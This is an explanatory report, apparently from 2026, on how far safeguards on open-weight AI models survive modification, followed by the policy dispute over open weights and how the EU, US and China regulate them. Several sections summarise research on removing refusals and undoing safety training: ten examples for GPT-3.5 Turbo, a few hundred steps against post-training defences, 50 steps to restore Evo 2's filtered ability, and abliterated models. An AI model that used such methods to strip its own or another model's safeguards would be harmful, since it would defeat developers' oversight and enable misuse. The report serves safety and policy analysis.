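A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without its summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. This is a serious gap in the protection that filtering provides, because many people now use models that can search the web.

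How much it matters depends on what the user could do alone. If the information is easy to find, the user could read it without the model, so O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model would add little. But experts are better than novices at finding and judging technical information, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject might therefore be a poor research assistant even with a search tool. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

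Adding a post-training defence to the filtered models made them much worse at using the summaries. The defence failed when the researchers combined the summaries with fine-tuning, and no model in the study resisted that combination.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, so that an attacker would first have to correct it. This failed, and training on the false documents often improved the filtered models' scores on the unwanted topics, perhaps because the models learned the vocabulary and could guess better.

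### Doubts about larger and different models

The *Deep Ignorance* models had 6.9 billion parameters, were not trained as assistants, and were weaker than other open models of their size. Larger models learn more from each document, so the few documents a filter misses could matter more for them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering.

There is little evidence from larger models, and it is not encouraging. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it, so it is hard to tell whether the method itself failed or OpenAI filtered too weakly.

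Filtering also failed in Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Its developers had left out data on viruses that infect humans. In a Princeton blog post, Wei, Siegel and Henderson report that 50 steps of further training restored the missing ability in less than an hour on one H100. They also found signs of the knowledge in the model's internal activity before any further training, probably because the remaining data had a lot in common with the removed data, so the model could fill in much of what was missing. Wei and colleagues stress that Evo 2's predictions are still too unreliable for easy misuse. On one task, the correlation between its predictions and the true values was only about 0.2.

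Evo 2 and *Deep Ignorance* gave such different results partly because their filters left different information in the training data. A fact about a laboratory technique may appear in only a few documents, and a model trained without them has little to infer it from. Hacking may be closer to the Evo 2 case, because ordinary programming material covers much of what an attacker needs to know.

### Training a finished model to resist alteration

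Retraining from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to protect existing models. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material, while keeping its activity on harmless material the same. Other methods simulate an attacker during training so that the model learns to withstand further changes.

Casper and colleagues (2026) found that further training had consistently undone the best of these defences, often within dozens of steps. Developers often report that their models resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only a few hundred steps. The defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The tests in the review date from 2025 or earlier, so a newer method may have done better.

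| What the developer relied on | Further training in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 examples | Almost completely removed |
| Post-training designed to resist alteration | Dozens to several hundred steps | Defences failed |
| Filtered DNA data in Evo 2 | 50 steps | Ability recovered |
| Filtered biology text in *Deep Ignorance* | About 10,000 steps | Mostly held |

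The steps in these tests differed in size, so the table gives only a rough comparison. The developers' own results also differed from those of other researchers. This is a reason for caution about *Deep Ignorance* and K3.1 Pro, because in both cases the people who built the defence also tested it.

Post-training defences may fail because they leave most of the knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" around them. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper. Refusals are easy to lose for much the same reason.

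### Missing knowledge and changed preferences

Filtering seems to protect against new knowledge much better than against new behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had pre-trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. Two earlier studies found that models trained on such filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate through prompts, and suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

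O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this applies to a model's tendencies, such as being rude or complying with a harmful request, but not to precise technical facts. The hypothesis is consistent with how easily researchers have removed refusals and reversed emergent misalignment.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to do the task well, which helps explain the difference. A model that can already predict how both a polite and a rude person would answer needs very little extra information to switch between them, so the program is short. If the model has never learned a set of technical facts and cannot infer them, the program has to contain them. Filtering the training data therefore lengthens the program for tasks that require those facts, but hardly changes the program for making the model rude.

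An attacker who wants to restore knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data needs other data that contains it, and may not have any. Filtering therefore creates a lasting obstacle only when the missing information is hard to get elsewhere. Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek's political answers because facts about Tiananmen are easy to find. Even if DeepSeek had removed every mention of the protests from its pre-training data, Perplexity could have supplied the facts from an encyclopedia. Someone who wants to change a model's preferences can usually write the training examples themselves or have another model write them.

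Moonshot's cyber filter therefore does not protect the values Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro. Another company could still replace the model's political opinions, remove its refusals or train it to flatter its users without any cyber data. A developer could hardly prevent this by filtering out text that shows undesirable values, because it would have to remove most fiction, history and journalism. A model that had never read about dishonesty would also be poor at recognizing it.

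### Delaying the release of the weights

A developer that doubts its safeguards can also launch a model first and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did when it took two more weeks to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its controls. Moonshot planned a shorter gap for K3, which it launched on 16 July with a promise to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in between. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 11 days after announcing it.

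Casper and colleagues explain that while a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. It could even let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers to learn what they would do with the weights. Casper and colleagues add that the developer would usually not want to restrict the fine-tuning data in that case, since the aim is to see realistic misuse before anyone can download the model.

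They also consider technical forms of partial release, none of which is ready for a large model. A developer could keep some of a model's layers on its own servers and let users run the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. It could make the model run only on approved hardware, which few users would have. Or it could release the weights encrypted, but current methods handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

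A delay also gives other people a little time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models lagged four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and two more weeks would lengthen that lag by roughly 7% to 12%. A software company might fix a few urgent flaws in those two weeks, but probably not much more.

Two weeks is also too short to pre-train a large model again on filtered data. Z.ai could improve GLM-5.3's refusals and monitor its hosted service better, but neither would do much to control downloaded copies. If testing had shown that GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to release, Z.ai's most effective option would have been to keep the weights private.

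## The 2026 dispute over open weights and the rules for modified models

On 20 July 2026, a week before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, news broke that some officials in the Trump administration wanted to ban Chinese AI models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that around the same time Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Dozens of technology companies objected in an open letter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign it and published his own position three days later. Amodei and the companies that signed all opposed a ban but disagreed about whether developers should have to test a model before releasing its weights.

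### The letter and its signatories

The letter came out on 24 July with about 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied (PPC Land, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the full text.

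The signatories ask policymakers not to prohibit open weights and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also want more computing power for start-ups and researchers. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique but accept targeted action against unlawful copying. Much of their case is economic. A business with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on one supplier, and it keeps whatever it gains by adapting the model.

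Their best argument is that if attackers use advanced AI, cyber defenders need models of similar ability, and relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. The letter offers no data for this, but Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had just provided a good example when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models blocked the work. Other security researchers had complained that Anthropic's guardrails stopped their defensive work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

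The signatories also argue that openness lets outsiders find and fix faults, as with open-source software. There is good evidence that outsiders find faults. For example, Rager and colleagues discovered that the rounded version of R1 1776 had started refusing again, which was possible because they could run it themselves. Fixing faults is harder. Most users of open-source software want fixes, but a person who has deliberately removed a model's refusals does not want them restored, and the signatories concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

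Many signatories would profit from more open models. The State of AI points out that Nvidia would sell more processors to thousands of companies running their own models than to a handful of large providers. Microsoft rents out both open and closed models. Featherless and Applied Compute, which also signed, host and fine-tune open models. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are harder to explain, because restrictions on Chinese competitors would help both companies sell closed models. But both release some open weights, and the letter didn't commit them to anything.

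### Amodei's reply

In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei writes that the company has never advocated a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army.

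His second fear is misuse. He thinks open models may be riskier in this respect because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead proposes tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

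Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years, as even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, showed. His warning is about future models. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss was still worse than experts at diagnosing failed laboratory procedures. But since nobody can recall published weights, waiting for proof of harm would be a poor way to deal with this risk.

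Amodei's proposals would also benefit his company. Anthropic sells only closed models and is preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at a trillion dollars, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. But he rejects the ban that would have protected American AI companies most directly.

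The testing proposal would probably affect open models more than closed ones, despite sounding neutral. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters, limit who uses it and apply again. A developer of open weights can't rely on either measure. The same pass mark could therefore end open releases above some level of capability while closed ones continued. That may be right if the danger is real, but it would restrict openness in practice. The law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

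David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to any agency that approves models. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices, and predicted that it would create long queues and put the US at a disadvantage to China, which he said would not adopt the same constraints (Fortune (2026)). Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest, but he offers no evidence for this.

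Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides discussing different dangers. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and their example is hacking, where a defender with a good model can find and repair flaws. Amodei's example is a pandemic, which might kill millions of people before the harm is demonstrated. It would be consistent to release a model that is good at hacking and withhold one that is good at designing viruses, but a single test of "dangerous capability" would make it difficult to distinguish between them.

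### Who should choose a model's values

The letter and the reply are mostly about what models can do. Open weights also let people choose a model's values, and some supporters think this is the best reason to release the weights.

They first point out that people disagree about religion, family, history and politics. If a few companies supply nearly everyone's AI, those companies' employees decide how hundreds of millions of people hear these subjects described. Perplexity could change R1's answers about Tiananmen only because DeepSeek had released the weights. A government may also want a model that doesn't depend on a foreign company's goodwill, which was one of the aims behind Korea's A.X K2. Speakers of a small language may have no way to get a good model except by adapting an open one, since they are too few to interest a large developer. Toh and Jain, who oppose releasing the most capable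 models, list adaptation for underserved languages among the real benefits of open weights.

The opposing case is that some choices harm people who had no part in them. If someone removes a model's refusals and uses it to attack a hospital, the attack can harm patients who never agreed to the change. The developer can't see this happening or switch off the altered copy afterwards.

The arguments from pluralism and from harm to outsiders are strongest for different kinds of change. Pluralism is a good reason to let a Catholic school and a secular one use models with different accounts of marriage, but a poor reason to let either have a model that helps make a nerve agent, because hardly any moral or political tradition requires one. Harm to outsiders is a strong objection to removing refusals for dangerous requests, but a weak objection to most changes of opinion. Much of the public argument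 could therefore end in agreement that people may choose a model's opinions but not remove its refusals to help with weapons. However, nobody has a reliable way to allow changes of opinion while preventing the removal of those refusals in a model whose weights are public. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so people who change only a model's opinions may make it less safe by accident.

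"User choice" is also misleading in many cases, because the person who chooses a model's values is not the person who reads its answers. Zetrix chose how NurAI would speak to Malaysians about LGBT people, and Ola decided what its model would say about Narendra Modi. Their customers could choose another chatbot, but only if they knew what the company had changed. Open weights can spread the power to set values from a few AI developers to thousands of companies and governments without giving ordinary people much more of it.

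The two arguments conflict most directly over a model's whole pattern of priorities. An owner might want a model that puts loyalty to its owner above honesty to everyone else. That is a choice of values, but it could also hurt the people the model deals with, so both arguments apply to it. There is still only limited evidence that outsiders can reliably install such priorities, so this conflict matters less for now than the one over refusals.

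Toh and Jain propose basing access to models on their capability. Anyone could download weak models made for learning, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and nobody could publish the weights of the strongest. This would preserve most of the benefits of pluralism, because changing a model's political answers doesn't require frontier capability. But people who wanted unusual values or a minority language would have to accept a weaker model, which would be a real disadvantage for a country that relied on it for science or medicine. Regulators would also decide who may use which model, and they can be as biased as companies.

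China's draft export rules would restrict several technologies, including translation systems for languages spoken in China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) classes the controls on minority languages as mainly a matter of state security. The rules show how a government that controls access to models could use that power to restrict the kind of adaptation that supporters of open weights want to protect.

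### The European rule of one third

If someone retrains a model and sells it, either the original developer or the person who changed it could be responsible for what it does. The European Union has the clearest published rule. Its AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

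For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the line is

(9 × 10²⁴) / 3 = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The small fine-tuning run discussed earlier, on 10 million tokens, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 50 billion active parameters. The threshold is a million times higher. Reaching it at the H100 speed and price used for K3 would take about 2.1 million processor-hours and cost roughly $5.5 million.

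None of the well-known changes to open models comes close to using a third of the original model's training compute. Perplexity used perhaps 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations to make R1 1776, while a third of R1's estimated training compute is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 28,000 times as much. Removing Kimi K2.5's refusals cost $500, which would buy at most about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A third of the pre-training compute of K2.5's predecessor, Kimi K2, is more than 3,000 times that. Under this test, people can replace a model's political answers or remove its refusals without becoming its provider.

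The rule makes sense if its purpose is to find people who have built effectively a new model. It is fairly easy to check, and it spares thousands of small companies paperwork designed for large developers. But it measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to how much the model's values changed, since ten examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

A modifier below the threshold can still have other duties. Anyone who sells a product built on the model, such as a tool for choosing job applicants, may be responsible for that product under other parts of the Act. Using an altered model to commit a crime is still a crime. These rules apply to uses, so they mostly don't cover a person who only removes a model's refusals and posts the result.

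The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and don't bind the courts, and they describe the one-third threshold as indicative. If the modifier of one of the most capable models can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This rule is useful for Chinese models. Moonshot, for example, has not said how many tokens it used to pre-train K3. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models in August 2026.

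The Act exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Under the guidelines, models also lose the exemption if their licences restrict use based on the user's size or require separate commercial agreements. Kimi K3's licence does both, so K3 would probably not qualify even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

### American policy

According to Toh and Jain, the NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build its ability to monitor them and act later. That advice predates R1, and the models the NTIA considered were much weaker than K3.

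In the summer of 2026, federal law still did not require AI models to be tested before release. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory tests of the most capable models. The government does test open models through CAISI, including GLM-5.2 and K3, but CAISI has no power to stop a release, and a Chinese company can ignore its findings.

A ban on Chinese weights would face legal problems. Peter Harrell, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, has suggested that downloading a model may count as receiving "information", which the law exempts from some trade controls (cited in Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, *Kimi's Tightrope*). If he is right, the government could more easily bar a company from doing business with Moonshot than from using weights Moonshot has published.

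California has gone further than the federal government. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure used in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached that figure, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The law therefore does not cover the strongest Chinese open models, and a limit based only on training computation will continue to exclude them as long as their developers are short of processors.

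### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would require a licence to export a model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

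| Rule | Where the line is | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Near the line, at an estimated 1–1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| EU guidelines, modifier becomes a provider | A third of the original training | About 3–6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Well below |
| China's draft | 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters or a top-ten place | Above on parameters, but exempt as already public |

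The limit on parameters suits large mixture-of-experts models better than the limit on computation does. According to ChinaTalk, only four Chinese models since mid-2024 have had more than two trillion parameters. A developer could stay under the limit by making its next model slightly smaller, though the rules would still apply if the model ranked high enough.

Open releases would get an "automatic" licence. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that no such procedure yet exists for technology. For goods, an automatic import licence usually takes ten working days. He expects the ministries to monitor releases more than obstruct them, since open models are important to China's AI strategy, but he notes that they could later use the procedure to delay or block a release.

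In the meantime, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 4 November, less than three weeks after the draft came out. The interim rules evidently did not prevent this very large open release.

The draft would ban some exports outright, including AI that is very good at producing and running malicious code or escaping from the isolated systems used to test it. A commerce ministry spokesperson said one reason was the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, with its filtered cyber training, eight days after the draft. Moonshot must have planned the filtering earlier, though it may have known what the ministries were considering.

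This part of the draft weakens Sacks' claim that China would not accept constraints on its models. But it doesn't support Amodei's hope for global testing, because a country can ban the export of dangerous models and still build them for use at home. The draft also protects Chinese companies' technology and gives the government something to bargain with.

Both governments are trying to control the movement of the original developer's weights across borders. Neither the Chinese draft nor the American proposals address what happens if someone in a third country then changes the model's values. The Chinese draft would exempt K3 because it is already public. ChinaTalk observes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules take effect.

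### What Kimi K3's licence requires

Licences are another way to control a model after release. Willison (2026) explains in *27th July 2026* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 licence required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. K3's licence, which Moonshot posted on Hugging Face, adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

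The condition covers services that let customers run or fine-tune the model with control over the inputs or training data. It does not cover products that use the model only for particular features, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Companies can use K3 internally without an agreement. The threshold counts a company's total revenue, so a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to K3 would be exempt, while a large cloud provider would need an agreement before selling any. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) gives this example and reports that Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of the revenue from Microsoft, DigitalOcean and others.

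Licence terms vary among other Chinese developers. Alibaba put a revenue condition on Qwen3.8-Max but kept the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for a smaller model. MiniMax replaced a ban on commercial use with a $20 million threshold. DeepSeek and Zhipu still release models under the MIT licence, which allows almost anything. A company that dislikes Moonshot's terms can therefore avoid them by using a slightly weaker model.

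The terms that set K3's licence apart from the MIT licence concern money and credit, and they don't require anyone to keep the values Moonshot gave the model. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" even if it uses a modified version. This could cause confusion, because a company could replace K3's political answers entirely and still have to display that name.

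The need for an agreement gives the American government a power over K3 that it may not have had over K2. Webster and Xu argue that a cloud company with a contract is clearly doing business with Moonshot, so sanctions or controls on transactions with foreign adversaries could apply. Moonshot may have made K3 easier to ban from American cloud services by trying to earn money from them. Such measures would be much harder to apply to a company that downloads K3 for its own use.

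### Where someone can still intervene

The developer has the most control, but only before release. It can test a version of the model with the refusals removed, filter the training data or keep the weights private. Once the weights are out, it can sue a company that breaks the licence, but an anonymous person who removes the refusals has little to fear from a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues object that the decision to release rests on each developer's judgement. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more testing in July 2025, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without presenting comparable evaluations.

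A site that hosts the files can remove altered models, label them or ask users to identify themselves. Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" in 2026, according to CBS News, so it evidently does not remove them routinely. Removing them would stop only casual users and would also affect researchers. Labels would be less disruptive, and a company would at least learn from them that the developer's safety tests no longer apply to the model.

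Cloud providers have more control over the use of larger models. Most people who run K3 will have to rent processors from a company that knows who is paying. The provider could refuse known criminals, respond to a court order, or set its own terms. Databricks, for example, forbids customers who use Kimi models through its service from training competing models on them or their outputs. But providers generally don't inspect what runs on the processors they rent out, and doing so would take away the privacy that led some customers to choose open weights. This control also weakens as small models improve, because people can run them on graphics cards they already own.

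A fine-tuning service can see the training examples and test the finished model, as OpenAI did for its customers. After a model's release, the service is the only company involved when the model's values change. It could screen for obvious attempts to remove refusals and warn customers whose harmless data had accidentally weakened them. A determined attacker could disguise the data, or rent processors and train the model without the service. If the service lets customers download the trained weights, as Tinker does, it loses control of those weights once they are downloaded.

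The final user is the easiest party to hold responsible once identified, but is also the hardest to monitor. A private individual can run an altered model for years without anyone finding out. A company that offers one to the public can't hide as easily, because it needs customers. A government could require the company to disclose which model it uses and which subjects it has retrained the model on, and test the answers in every language the company offers. China Media Project learned much of what it reported about NurAI and Ola by asking such models questions.

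Ordinary regulation can cover changes to a model's opinions that affect many people, because somebody has to offer the changed model to the public. Disclosure would address the main complaint about these changes, which is that readers don't know who chose the answers. It would not stop someone from removing a model's refusals in private, because that person doesn't need an audience. For dangerous capabilities, the decision to publish the weights is the last point at which anyone can reliably act.
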